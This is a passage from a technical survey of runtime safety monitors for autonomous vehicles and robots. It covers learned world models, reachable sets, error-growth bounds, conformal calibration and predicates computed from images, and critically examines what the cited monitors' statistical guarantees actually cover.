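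The computed interval can be wider than the true range. The two are equal if the formula contains no "not", every h rises or stays level as any component of the state rises, and each predicate's own interval is exact. The distance requirement meets these conditions. For a formula that doesn't meet them, Baird and colleagues simulated a mass moving along a line under small disturbances and found the true range by optimisation at each of 119 time steps. The computed interval was exact at 107 steps and at most 10% too wide at 116. It took 1.4 milliseconds to compute on average, compared with 15 for the optimisation. However, they had the exact equation of motion and a stated limit on the disturbances, which a learned model doesn't provide.

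### Which futures to include

The result for the two cars depends on the assumption that the closing speed changes by at most 0.2 per step. With a limit of 0.1, the smallest gap at step 4 is 2.2 m and the monitor certifies the 2 m requirement. If the limit allowed for a car's full braking power, the monitor would almost never certify the requirement in ordinary traffic.

Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors*, object to worst-case limits because they cause too many false alarms. A car waiting at a red light could in theory accelerate across the junction, and a monitor that always allows for this raises alarms constantly. They instead use a learned trajectory predictor to find the set of positions another car might occupy. The predictor describes the car's position at each future step as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions,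 each with its own probability, for example one for driving on and one for braking. Their method finds the smallest union of ellipses that holds a chosen share of the total probability, then uses conformal prediction to scale the ellipses until they contain recorded positions often enough. The planned path passes if it stays outside the ellipses. On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded real traffic, they report a better balance of missed dangers and false alarms than with worst-case sets or uncalibrated predictions.

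They also prove that a set holding all of the probability is the same as the classical reachable set, apart from regions with no volume, if the distribution covers every permitted input. The smallest set holding a lower share leaves out the least likely futures first. Suppose both clouds are the same size, braking has a probability of 2%, and the chosen share is 95%. By their formula, the smallest union gives the braking cloud no ellipse, and scaling can enlarge only the ellipse for driving on. With a share of 99%, the union covers about three quarters of the braking cloud. So unless the chosen share is very close to 100%, the set can miss the dangerous future just as a single forecast can.

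### How model error grows

The sets described so far contain every future the model allows. To contain every future of the real system, they must also account for the model's errors, which grow as the model is applied to its own predictions.

Two numbers determine how fast. The one-step error ε (epsilon) is the largest distance between the state the model predicts and the state the system actually reaches from the same starting point. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Let e(k) be the distance between the predicted and the actual state after k steps, with e(0) = 0. At the next step, the existing error grows by a factor of at most L, and the model adds a new error of at most ε:

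e(k+1) ≤ L × e(k) + ε

This gives e(1) ≤ ε, e(2) ≤ ε + Lε, and so on. After k steps, the sum of this geometric series is

e(k) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is 1, the bound is kε. If L is below 1, the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L), because the system shrinks old errors as the model adds new ones. *Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (2024) includes the term L^k × e(0) for an error in the starting state, such as a sensor error. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly bounds the error of random models.

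For ε = 0.1 m, the bound on the error in metres is:

| | 4 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| L = 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| L = 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 18.7 |

The value of L hardly matters over four steps, but over twenty it determines whether the monitor can certify anything. If a forecast meets a distance requirement with 1.2 m to spare and L = 1.2, the bound stays below that margin for six steps. Halving the one-step error to 0.05 m extends this to only nine steps, and cutting it to a tenth of its original value extends it to 17. *SJEPA* (2026), which describes a way of learning compact world models, concludes that good one-step accuracy does not imply accurate long forecasts, so developers have to test the two separately.

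Nested requirements are affected most because their horizons add up. The formula "within 5 steps, a phase of 10 safe steps begins" has a horizon of 15 steps, for which the bound is 7.2 m. The monitor can confirm a safe phase that ends at step 15 only if the forecast has a margin of more than 7.2 m at that step.

The step length also matters, because L and ε are both defined per step. If the steps are ten times shorter, the same physical behaviour has an L of about 1.02 instead of 1.2. The bound over a given number of seconds stays about the same if ε also falls to a tenth, but part of a learned model's error may come from sensor noise, which does not shrink with the step.

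The bound is a worst case that assumes all the errors push in the same direction and every step stretches them by the full factor, so actual forecasts are often much better. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that L is still usually above 1 in chaotic systems and where a robot makes contact with objects. It also attributes the growth to applying the model repeatedly, not to the one-step error. A network that predicts the state 20 steps ahead directly avoids this repetition, and it has the tighter bound whenever its error is below the value in the table.

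### Where the error bound comes from

A proof about reachable sets has the form "if the model's error is at most ε, then the sets contain every future". The arithmetic behind the conclusion is exact, but it takes ε as given. When engineers know a system only from recordings, they cannot calculate the model's largest error over all states, so they have to assume a value for ε or estimate one from data.

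The states that the one-step error bound ε must cover depend on the version of the bound. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the L of the true system, so ε has to hold at the states the model predicts. The real system may never visit those states, so recordings may contain nothing to compare them with. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses the L of the learned model, which makes the requirement easier to meet because ε has to hold only at states the real system visits. A program can also bound this L from the network's weights, although such bounds tend to be loose for large networks. An L measured on sample trajectories has the same weakness as ε, so *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) treats its measured value as a practical indicator and not as a certified constant.

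Suppose an engineer has 999 held-out drives, measures the one-step error at each of 20 steps, and takes the largest value as ε. By the ranking argument of conformal prediction, the next drive's error exceeds ε at any given step with probability at most 1 in 1,000, and at one or more of the 20 steps with probability at most 2%. The sets therefore contain the whole next drive with probability at least 98%, provided it comes from the same source as the recorded ones. This guarantee is statistical, and exact set calculations afterwards cannot make it stronger.

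### Calibrating the sets and training the controller

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measure the error directly at every step of the forecast instead of using the growth formula. Their learned model predicts K states from a known starting state under a given controller, and calibration gives each predicted state a radius, as in the indirect method. A verifier then checks whether any of the resulting sets touches the unsafe region. This method requires no value for L and can be used when the real system behaves randomly.

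Wide sets nearly always touch the unsafe region, so training also teaches the controller to keep the sets small and safe. The controller is a neural network that learns by trial and error to earn a reward, such as one for moving a drone towards its goal. It receives a penalty when a set leaves the safe region. A second network estimates the sets' radii during training. The training horizon starts short and gradually lengthens. The estimated radii carry no guarantee, so a separate calibration follows training.

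The final guarantee covers starting states that the verifier has not seen. It draws N of them and counts the number V for which all K sets are safe. If δ is the error probability of the calibration and γ (gamma) that of the sampling, the probability that a run stays safe is at least

(V/N − √(ln(2/γ)/(2N))) × (1 − δ) × (1 − γ)

Ma and colleagues used 1,000 calibration runs, N = 2,000 starting states, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. The square root is then 0.03, so even if every starting state passes, the formula gives 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. A higher figure would require a smaller δ, which makes the sets larger.

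The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, including lane following, drone control, and balancing a pole on a cart. For the cart, the guarantee remained useful for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the controllers trained with five rival methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. For the drones, two of the rival methods achieved long guarantees, but only because the drones hovered near the start, which earned almost no reward. Every task required only that the state stay in a safe region, so the tests did not include response requirements or other nested formulas.

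The proof has a gap because it assumes that the calibrated sets are reliable for every individual starting state, while conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. The failures could be concentrated in the states that the verifier passes. If a share x of the starting states passes, the proof gives x(1 − δ), but the average guarantee supports only x − δ. With δ = 0.1, the difference is negligible when nearly all states pass (0.873 and 0.870 for x = 0.97) but larger when half do (0.45 and 0.40). The published conclusions would probably still hold after the correction, since they concern controllers for which most starting states pass. Ma and colleagues name a different limitation, the assumption that the current state is known perfectly, as the most important open problem.

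### Extrapolating from the last few states

Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, use no trained model. Their monitor fits a polynomial to the most recent states and extends it into the future. With degree 1, it continues at the latest speed, like the widely used time-to-collision measure. Degree 2 includes the latest change in speed. For gap readings of 6.0, 5.1 and 4.0 m, the last change is −1.1 and the change before it was −0.9, so the second difference is −0.2 and the prediction m steps ahead is

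4.0 − 1.1m − 0.1m²

This gives 2.8 m after one step and 1.4 m after two, compared with 2.9 m and 1.8 m for the straight line. Both predictions fall below the 2 m limit at the second step.

The error bound follows from Taylor's theorem, which limits how far a smooth curve can depart from its Taylor polynomial. If the speed is known exactly and the acceleration never exceeds B, a straight-line forecast is wrong by at most Bt²/2 after t seconds. For B = 4 m/s², that is 0.5 m after half a second, 2 m after one second and 8 m after two. The full bound also allows for the error in estimating speed and acceleration from samples. It grows as a power of time, which is much slower than exponential growth over long horizons, but it is valid only if B limits the acceleration throughout the forecast period. Tyre grip limits a car's acceleration, so B can be derived from physics for a straight-line forecast.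 Limits on higher derivatives are harder to justify for a system whose inner workings are unknown.

The monitor applies the safety condition only to the predicted states and does not use this bound to allow for error, so its warnings are not guaranteed. Adding the bound to each prediction would turn the forecast into a set of states, but would also cause more false alarms.

The tests therefore show how well the extrapolation works in practice. The main test used a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car, which had to stay more than 0.5 m from the edges of the track. One group of controllers followed a planned path, and the other steered towards the widest free space.

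| Controller | Look-ahead (s) | Violations predicted: polynomial (%) | Violations predicted: straight line (%) | Safe cases without alarm: polynomial (%) | Safe cases without alarm: straight line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.5 | 99.9 | 95.4 | 98.6 | 95.8 |
| | 1.0 | 99.1 | 87.0 | 90.1 | 76.4 |
| Free space | 0.5 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 94.6 | 98.2 |
| | 1.0 | 99.7 | 91.1 | 73.8 | 80.2 |

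The polynomial missed very few violations, but its false alarms increased sharply with the look-ahead. With a one-second look-ahead, the free-space controllers triggered about 1.8 false alarms for every correct one. These controllers drive less smoothly, so their higher derivatives are larger. Beyond about 0.8 seconds, the straight line had slightly smaller errors than the polynomial. For a simulated F-16 and a look-ahead of 50 steps (about 1.7 seconds), the predicted safety margin was off by an average of 72 feet with the polynomial and 109 feet with the straight line. The monitor takes about one or two milliseconds per observation.

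### Checking every region in advance

Reachable sets for a complicated system can take too long to compute while the system is running. In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) instead divide the states into small cells and compute a safety probability for each cell in advance. The monitor then looks up these probabilities in a table at run time.

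One example is a pair of simulated water tanks that must neither run empty nor overflow within the next 10 steps. Each tank holds 100 units and loses 4.3 per step, and a controller can add 13.5 per step to one tank at a time. In the simplified model, one cell covers levels from 50 to 51. If the controller fills a tank in that cell, the level rises by 9.2, to between 59.2 and 60.2. This range overlaps two cells, so the simplified model allows a move to either. A model checker then computes the probability of safety using the more dangerous move each time, so the result should be no higher than the real probability.

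The sensors are noisy and sometimes report an empty or a full tank, so a filter estimates how likely each water level is. Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues ran 100 simulations to record how often the estimate was wrong and by how much, and put those frequencies into the model. The model is therefore pessimistic about how the water moves, but it uses average rates and sizes for the perception errors. The researchers prove that the monitor never overstates safety if the model as a whole is pessimistic and the filter's probabilities are accurate, but they say they cannot prove the first condition.

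In 500 test runs, 74 of which ended with a tank empty or overflowing, the monitor's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.0025 on average. When the monitor was given the true water levels, to test the model alone, its overconfidence averaged 0.0046 over all predictions. A model that was pessimistic everywhere would have zero overconfidence, apart from chance. This supports the claim that the model is nearly pessimistic in this example, but doesn't establish it for other systems.

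The proof also assumes that, once the true water level is known, the monitor's output adds no information about safety. The results cast doubt on this. The monitor that used the filter's probabilities distinguished safe from unsafe cases almost as well as the one that used the true levels. Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues suggest that this is because the probabilities also indicate how well the filter will work in the near future. If so, the assumption is false, because a tank whose filter is estimating the level poorly is in more danger than another tank at the same level.

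The main practical limit is the number of cells. Two tanks with 101 levels each and five control settings make 51,005 starting states, and checking them took about 24 hours on a server running 50 checks at a time. A third tank would multiply the number of states by at least 101, so the calculation would take more than three months even if each check took no longer.

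## Predicates computed from images and learned representations

The water-tank monitor gets a noisy reading of the quantity in its formula, but a camera does not measure such quantities directly. Checking "the gap is at least 2 m" requires a gap in metres, while a system that drives from images has only pixels, and its world model has only latent states, whose individual numbers have no agreed meaning. The gap has to be computed from the pixels or latent states, and a mistake in that step can affect every verdict the monitor gives.

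Researchers have tried three ways of doing this. One is to train a network to estimate the gap and then use h = gap − 2 as before. Another is to collect pictures of cars that are too close and call a scene unsafe when its latent state lies near theirs. The third is to train a classifier on examples that people have labelled.

| Approach | h for "not too close" | What people must supply | Unit of the margin |
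|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | estimated gap − 2 | images with the true gap | metres |
| Latent distance | distance to the reference images − threshold | reference images, and labelled frames to set the threshold | distance in the latent space |
| Learned predicate | output of a classifier | labelled images or labelled runs | none, or a probability |

### Estimating the quantities from images

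Hoxha and colleagues estimate physical quantities. Their network compresses 64 × 64 pixel overhead images into a latent state of 128 numbers and estimates robustness values from that state. The monitor needs the true positions of everything in the scene for training and calibration, but only the images when in use. They also want to check new formulas without retraining, which isn't possible with a network that predicts only the result for one formula.

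The network could output the value of h for every predicate at every step of the window. For seven predicates and a window of 17 steps (the present one and the 16 before it), that is 119 numbers. The output can be shorter if the engineer fixes a list of building blocks, called atoms, in advance. In the experiments, each atom applies a backward "always" or "eventually" to one predicate over one of five windows, for example "the front has been clear for the last four steps". This gives 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 atoms. The list of their robustness values is called the semantic basis, and the monitor can use it to compute the value of any formula that joins atoms with "and" and "or".

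Hoxha and colleagues prove that no representation with less information supports the whole family of formulas. Each atom is a formula in the family, so any representation that yields every formula must also yield every atom. The theorem doesn't establish whether a network can learn these 70 numbers from images. The saving also depends on the fixed list. All five windows start at the present step, so the family excludes the recovery requirement, under which a recovery must follow each of several earlier steps. The engineer could add this requirement as an atom, but would then have to retrain the network.

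### Why one calibration can cover many formulas

A formula in this family is a combination of minimums and maximums, so its output never falls when an input rises. Lower bounds on the atoms therefore give a lower bound on every formula built from them, just as lower bounds on the parts do in the indirect method.

Suppose the network estimates a robustness of 1.2 for a distance atom and 0.5 for a speed atom, and calibration gives allowances of 0.3 and 0.2. The lower bounds are then 0.9 and 0.3. The lower bound is 0.3 for "distance and speed" and 0.9 for "distance or speed". Both results hold as long as the bounds on the two atoms hold.

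Each calibration run gets a single scaled score, as with forecast states, but here the score is the largest overestimate of any atom relative to that atom's scale. The quantile of these scores sets the allowances for all 70 atoms, without dividing δ among them.

To get tighter bounds in their published results, Hoxha and colleagues score only the atoms that appear in the formula being checked, instead of using this shared allowance. They can recompute that score from stored errors without new data, but each certificate then has its own error probability, as in the direct method. The shared allowance avoids this, but it is at least as large as the formula-specific one, so using it can only reduce the number of certificates.

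### Calibrating before or after the temporal operators

The alternative tested, the rolling monitor, estimates only the seven predicate values at the present step, stores them, and applies the formula to the stored history. The network has less to learn, and the monitor can evaluate any past-time formula over the seven predicates that fits in the window, including the recovery requirement.

The rolling monitor subtracts its allowance from every stored value and then takes the minimum or maximum over time. The semantic-basis monitor estimates that minimum or maximum directly and then subtracts its allowance from the estimate.

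For example, suppose the true margins over five steps are 3.0, 3.0, 2.2, 1.6 and 1.2 m, and the rolling monitor overestimates the first as 4.0 m but gets the others right. The error is harmless because the minimum is still 1.2 m. A score taken before the temporal operator is 1.0 m, while a score taken after it is zero. A longer window contains more steps at which a harmless error can raise the score taken before the operator.

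The first test used a simulated robot crossing a junction while three pedestrians approached. There were 5,000 runs for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, with δ = 0.1. The table shows the results for "the front margin has always been kept" over windows of different lengths.

| Steps back | Allowance, semantic basis | Allowance, rolling | Steps certified, semantic basis (%) | Steps certified, rolling (%) |
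|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 96.7 | 95.8 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 87.4 | 60.0 |

The robot met this requirement at practically every step, so nearly all the missing certificates are due to conservative monitoring. The rolling monitor has the smaller allowance up to about three steps, but at 16 steps its allowance is four times as large as the other monitor's. A baseline that divided δ among all the predicate values in the window did much worse, with an allowance of 6.68 at 16 steps and certificates for 36.2% of steps.

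The comparison changes both the numbers the network estimates and the point at which calibration happens. One could also apply the formula to the rolling monitor's stored estimates and calibrate the result, as in the direct method of Lindemann and colleagues. This would keep the easier learning task and ignore harmless errors. It would need a separate calibration for each formula, but so do the allowances in the table.

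The semantic-basis network's encoder receives only the last four images, but the longest window covers 17 steps. To estimate the minimum over that window, the network presumably has to infer the first 13 steps from what usually happened before similar scenes in training. By contrast, the rolling monitor made an estimate at each of those steps, when it had the images.

### Results on recorded traffic

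Hoxha and colleagues tested the monitors on real traffic recorded in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They used 50,000 scenarios for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. Each scenario lasts 8.8 seconds and has 88 steps, so the test set has 49,896 steps. The researchers drew a small bird's-eye view of each scene instead of using photographs, so the test doesn't show how well the monitors would perform in glare or rain, or with a dirty lens.

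On this dataset, the semantic-basis monitor had a smaller allowance than the rolling monitor for every window length. With a window reaching four steps back, its allowance for the front margin was 0.82, compared with 1.64 for the rolling monitor, and it certified 96.9% of steps, compared with 91.0%. Both monitors had coverage above the 90% target for every formula.

One safety-critical predicate shows how little that coverage can imply about danger. The requirement that it hold over the window was met at 96% of steps. The semantic-basis monitor certified 85.0% of steps, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct. In 10,000 steps, this gives:

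- 400 unsafe steps;
- 8,500 certificates, of which 1.5%, or 127.5, are wrong;
- 127.5/400 = 31.9% of the unsafe steps certified as safe.

The wrong certificates make up 1.3% of all steps, well within the permitted 10%. The rolling monitor, which has a slightly larger allowance, certified 71.9% of steps and missed 10.4% of the unsafe ones, a third of the share missed by the monitor with the tighter bound.

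This problem can be hard to see when a formula is nearly always true. Hoxha and colleagues report no false certificates for a lane-change rule that requires clearance in front and on both sides, but the rule held at practically every test step, so there were almost no violations to miss. A conjunction of three safety-critical predicates held at 34% of steps, and the semantic-basis monitor certified it at only 2.6%.

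These figures come with a guarantee for one randomly chosen step of a run. A guarantee for every step uses the run's worst error as its score and is much more conservative. In the crossroad test with a window of one step back, the semantic-basis monitor's allowance rose from 0.33 to 5.78, and the share of certified steps fell from 98.9% to 54.2%. With the stronger guarantee, the reported precision was 100% for every formula, so no certificates were wrong. This guarantee also removes the rolling monitor's disadvantage on long windows, because it uses the worst error of the whole run regardless of window length. On the Waymo data, the rolling monitor's allowance for the front margin was 4.27 for all three window lengths, and it certified more steps than the semantic-basis monitor.

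Even the stronger guarantee covers only the past and present, because none of the formulas refers to future steps. Extending it to the future would require the network to estimate robustness over future steps, and the calibration to account for forecast error as well as the error in reading the images.

### Distances to reference images

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues against defining predicates through physical quantities. A gap is easy to express as a number, but "the gripper is holding the object" is not. An engineer would need separate detectors for "holding" and "dropping", each with its own errors. The paper proposes Embedding Temporal Logic, which instead builds predicates from distances between latent states, which it calls embeddings.

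The engineer supplies one or more reference images of the situation in question, and an encoder that someone has already trained turns them into latent states. The predicate is true when the current latent state is close enough to the nearest reference:

h = threshold − distance to the nearest reference image

The operators and robustness rules stay the same when predicates are computed from images. In one example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four frames, the distances from the reference images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so h, the threshold minus the distance, is 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The robustness of "always not grasped" is the smallest of these values, −0.018, and the rule is violated in the fourth frame, when the gripper takes hold. Different reference images can give the same rule different meanings.

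The predicate counts as true in a frame when the distance is no larger than a threshold. Kapoor and colleagues set this threshold in two ways, both using labelled frames. The first maximises the F1 score. The second uses conformal prediction to keep recall high, where recall is the share of true cases that the predicate detects. The score for each calibration run is the largest distance among the frames where the predicate is true, so a threshold at least that large detects all of them. The quantile rule then gives a threshold that, with probability at least 1 − δ, detects every such frame in a new run.

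Both thresholds were tested on 100 runs of a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. For the predicate "the car is at the goal", the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision, the share of detections that are correct, from 0.87 to 0.79.

Kapoor and colleagues describe this as the safer setting because missing an event is often worse than raising a false alarm. That is true of events the system should avoid, such as entering the zone around an obstacle. For events it is supposed to reach, a false detection is the dangerous mistake, because the monitor reports an arrival that has not happened. The conformal threshold makes false detections more common. It also did not improve recall in the obstacle zone, where high recall is the cautious choice; recall was 0.94 before and 0.92 after. A goal predicate would need the opposite calibration,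 based on the smallest distance among frames where the predicate is false.

The monitor was correct in more than 96% of frames, but a predicate that was never true would have been correct in about 95%, because the precision and recall imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames.

### Robot arms and look-alike scenes

In three simulated tasks with robot arms, the distance predicates had an average F1 score of 0.817. Two other monitors, which measure how unusual an image is compared with successful runs, scored 0.790 and 0.751. With the conformal threshold, the distance predicates' average fell to 0.789, about the same as the better of the other two.

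For real-robot data, Kapoor and colleagues used DROID, a large collection of recorded robot-arm demonstrations. On five episodes with several phases each, the distance predicates reached a mean F1 score of 0.813, against 0.390 for a vision-language model that received the frames and a description of the desired behaviour. The predicates also got the order of the phases right in four of the five episodes, while the vision-language model did so in two. The vision-language model was the two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about larger or newer models. The distance predicates, by contrast, used an encoder from a video model trained on DROID itself. On the only task with four phases, the vision-language model had the higher F1 score, 0.585 against 0.531, though it got the order wrong.

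The episode in which the distance predicates got the order wrong had phases that looked alike. This similarity can cause serious errors. In a separate test on 15 episodes, the predicate for "the gripper has released the object" had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.162 and an agreement of 0.163. A predicate gets such scores when it is true in nearly every frame, whether or not the robot has released anything. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go.

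The monitor still recognised the sequence "hold, then release" in all 15 episodes. This doesn't show that the individual predicates are correct, because every episode in that test contained such a sequence, and a "release" predicate that is almost always true will be true at some point after any grasp.

A margin of 0.082 also has no physical meaning, unlike a margin of 1.2 m between two cars. It measures movement in the latent space, and nobody knows how far a real gripper has to move to produce a latent movement of a given size.

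### Latent predicates on forecasts

All the results for distance predicates so far come from observed images. A world model's forecast is also a sequence of latent states, so the same formula can be applied to it without decoding the states into pixels or metres. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) does this with an earlier version of the logic. The planner samples many sequences of actions, runs each through the world model, computes the robustness of the predicted latent states and picks the sequence with the highest value. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from the new image.

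The method was tested in two simulators. In one, a robot moved through a house, guided by a world model that was trained on 10,000 expert runs and forecast 15 steps ahead. In the other, an arm pushed granules around a flat surface, using a model that was trained on 2,000 runs and forecast 10 steps ahead. With straight-line distance between latent states, the navigation tasks "visit a room", "visit either room" and "visit two rooms in turn" ended with robustness values of 0.0008, 0.0035 and 0.0001. All are positive, so the formulas counted as satisfied. With two other distance measures, the planner reached only the first room in the "visit two rooms in turn" task.

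These experiments show that a formula over predicted latent states can guide a robot. They give no error rate for the predicates, because the researchers did not compare each predicate's predicted truth value with its actual value at that step. The researchers also did not calibrate the thresholds, so a value of 0.0001 could be a comfortable margin or a coincidence. They ask what a distance of 0.1 between two images means, and they call the choice of thresholds an open problem. The measure of success in the granule test is also hard to interpret, because for the task of avoiding eight configurations, the researchers report the final distance to a goal image that does not appear in the formula.

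### Learning predicates from examples

A classifier trained on labelled images removes the need to choose a distance measure, but it too has trouble with predicted images. For instance, the image evaluator of Mao and colleagues was nearly perfect on real racing images but unreliable on distorted predicted ones.

Earlier work learned the formula but used hand-written predicates. *Learning Temporal Logic Predicates from Data with Statistical Guarantees* (Soroka, Sinha and Lall, 2024) uses "predicate" to mean what this report calls a formula. Its data were 1,600 synthetic trajectories in a plane, which pass through one of three boxes and avoid two others. A search program combined five hand-written conditions of the form "the trajectory eventually enters this box", using "and", "or" and "not", to find a formula that describes the data. It penalised formulas that the trajectories violate, formulas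 that they satisfy by a very wide margin (a sign that the formula is too general), and formulas that are always true or always false. Conformal prediction then gave a range for the formula's robustness on a new trajectory.

Soroka and colleagues point out that a poor choice of building blocks cannot break this guarantee and only makes the formula less meaningful. A guarantee can therefore hold for the value of a formula even if the formula expresses the wrong requirement. For example, a formula learned from ordinary driving describes what drivers usually do, so if most of them follow too closely, the formula will allow it.

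In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) learn the predicates themselves and also test them on forecasts. Their neurosymbolic method combines a neural network with explicit logical rules. In the harder of their two games, an agent on a 9 × 15 grid has to avoid lava, press a button to open a door, and reach a goal. The encoder assigns each cell a degree of truth from 0 to 1 for each of six concepts, such as "agent", "wall" and "lava".

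The cells are not labelled, and each training run has only three labels: whether the agent ever reached the goal, whether it ever stepped on lava and whether the door ever opened. The rest of the information comes from rules written as temporal formulas. For example, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, and there is no door on its right, then there is a wall there.

An encoder can satisfy such a rule without learning anything, by never detecting an agent. Andreoni and colleagues therefore stop the training signal from changing the "if" part of these rules, so that the rule about walls can affect only what the encoder reports about walls. Without this, the F1 score over all concepts dropped from 1.00 to 0.25. Training also failed when "and" and "or" were computed with the minimum and maximum, scoring 0.18. A minimum passes the training signal only to its smallest input,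 while a product, which worked, passes it to all of them. The minimum and maximum, which make calibration simple for Hoxha and colleagues, are thus a poor choice for learning the predicates.

The method forecasts by applying given transition rules to the concepts it reads from the first image. The baseline is a version of LeWorldModel, a purely neural world model that forecasts latent states. A linear classifier, trained with the true concepts, then reads the concepts from those states. The table gives the F1 score for the concepts that change during a run, which are the agent's position and the door.

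| Forecast | Training runs | Observed image | 10 steps ahead | 20 steps ahead | 40 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given rules | 3,200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Given rules | 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Neural world model | 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Neural world model | 50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The neural model's rows are the clearest evidence on whether predicates that work on observed latent states also work on predicted ones. With 50 training runs, the classifier makes no errors on observed images but gets much of what matters wrong on states predicted 40 steps ahead. This version of the model keeps a separate latent vector for each cell. The original design used a single vector for the whole image, and its score was close to zero after ten steps. Some of the error may come from the classifier rather than the forecast, because the classifier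 was trained on latent states of real images and then applied to predicted ones. Training it on forecasts as well would help separate the two causes.

The perfect scores in the first row are less surprising given that the game is deterministic, every concept is visible in a single image and the transition rules are complete. A correct reading of the first image therefore leads to a correct forecast any number of steps ahead. If the reading is wrong, the rules may not correct it. Another neurosymbolic method with the same rules and labels scored 0.51 for the moving concepts on observed images and 0.42 after 40 steps. In traffic, nobody has a complete set of rules for what the driver ahead will do, so part of the forecast would again have to come from a learned model.

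## Whether the error guarantee holds in deployment

A conformal guarantee can hold even when the system misreads images or makes wrong forecasts, because calibration measures the effect of these errors. The allowance C covers them as long as they are as common and as large in the calibration runs as in deployment. Researchers disagree about how useful "correct with probability 95%" is on the road. The figure is an average over all runs, most of which may never have been in danger, and it holds only while new runs resemble the calibration runs.

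### Three error rates

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 drives break the formula. A monitor that certifies every drive is wrong in 40 cases, or 4%, so it meets a 5% bound and detects nothing. The other two monitors in this table meet the bound as well:

| Drives certified | False certificates | Share of all drives | Share of certificates | Share of the 40 dangerous drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 4% | 100% |
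| 200 | 40 | 4% | 20% | 100% |
| 900 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 10% |

The conformal theorem limits false certificates only as a share of all drives. It doesn't limit the share of certificates that are false, which someone riding in a certified car needs to know, or the share of dangerous drives that get a certificate, which matters to an engineer who relies on the monitor to catch failures.

By the proof, a certificate can be false only if the forecast was too optimistic by more than C, which has probability at most δ. The probability that an issued certificate is false can therefore be as high as δ divided by the share of drives that get a certificate. If δ = 0.05 and 20% of drives get one, this probability can be as high as 25%.

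In an extreme case, the guarantee can hold even though every certificate is false. Suppose that in 4% of drives the model predicts a robustness of 1.0 and the actual value is −1. In the other 96% it predicts 0.2, and the actual value is 0.2 in half of them and −0.1 in the other half. With δ = 0.05 and a large calibration set, C is 0.3. Only the first group gets certificates, and all of them are false, but the guarantee holds because the error rate over all drives is 4%. Real predictors are unlikely to be this bad, but certificates go to the runs with the highest predictions, and those predictions are more likely than others to be overestimates.

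Lindemann and colleagues explain in a footnote that the probabilities in their theorem are unconditional. The theorem is easily read as a stronger, conditional guarantee because they state that the formula holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the predicted robustness exceeds C. An unconditional guarantee is in tension with their reason for monitoring, which is that a system certified in advance as 99% safe may be in the unsafe 1% today.

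They also suggest searching for the smallest δ at which a run still gets its certificate. In the example with nineteen calibration drives, the predicted robustness of 1.2 exceeds the 18th score (0.8) but not the 19th (1.5), so the smallest δ is 10%. If the monitor certified every drive whose smallest δ is 10% or less, at most 10% of all drives would get a false certificate. It would be a mistake to report this as a 10% risk for the present drive.

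The three rates also differ on real data. On the Waymo traffic recordings, Hoxha and colleagues again ran the baseline that divides δ among all the predicate values. With δ at 10%, it certified about 0.1% of steps for one safety-critical predicate, and 24.1% of those certificates were false. The guarantee still held easily, because the false certificates made up only about 0.02% of all steps. The 24.1% is imprecise because it rests on roughly fifty certificates, which may come from a few scenes. For the same predicate, the semantic-basis monitor's false certificates made up 2.8% of all steps, 8.6% of certificates and 7.4% of unsafe steps. For the predicate on which that monitor certified nearly a third of unsafe steps, only 1.5% of its certificates were false.

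To limit the share of dangerous runs that get a certificate, an engineer can calibrate on dangerous runs alone. Each run's score is its predicted robustness, and the monitor certifies a new run only if its predicted robustness exceeds the quantile of those scores. Lindemann and colleagues mention earlier work that used conformal prediction to control a monitor's false negatives. The difficulty is collecting enough dangerous runs. At δ = 0.05 the method needs at least 19, which takes about 475 drives if 4% of drives violate the formula and about 190,000 if one in 10,000 does.

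### Averages over situations

Suppose that 90% of the calibration drives were on dry roads and 10% on wet ones, and that the error bound holds in 99% of the dry drives but only 59% of the wet ones. The bound then holds in 95% of drives overall (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95), as requested, but it fails in 41% of wet drives.

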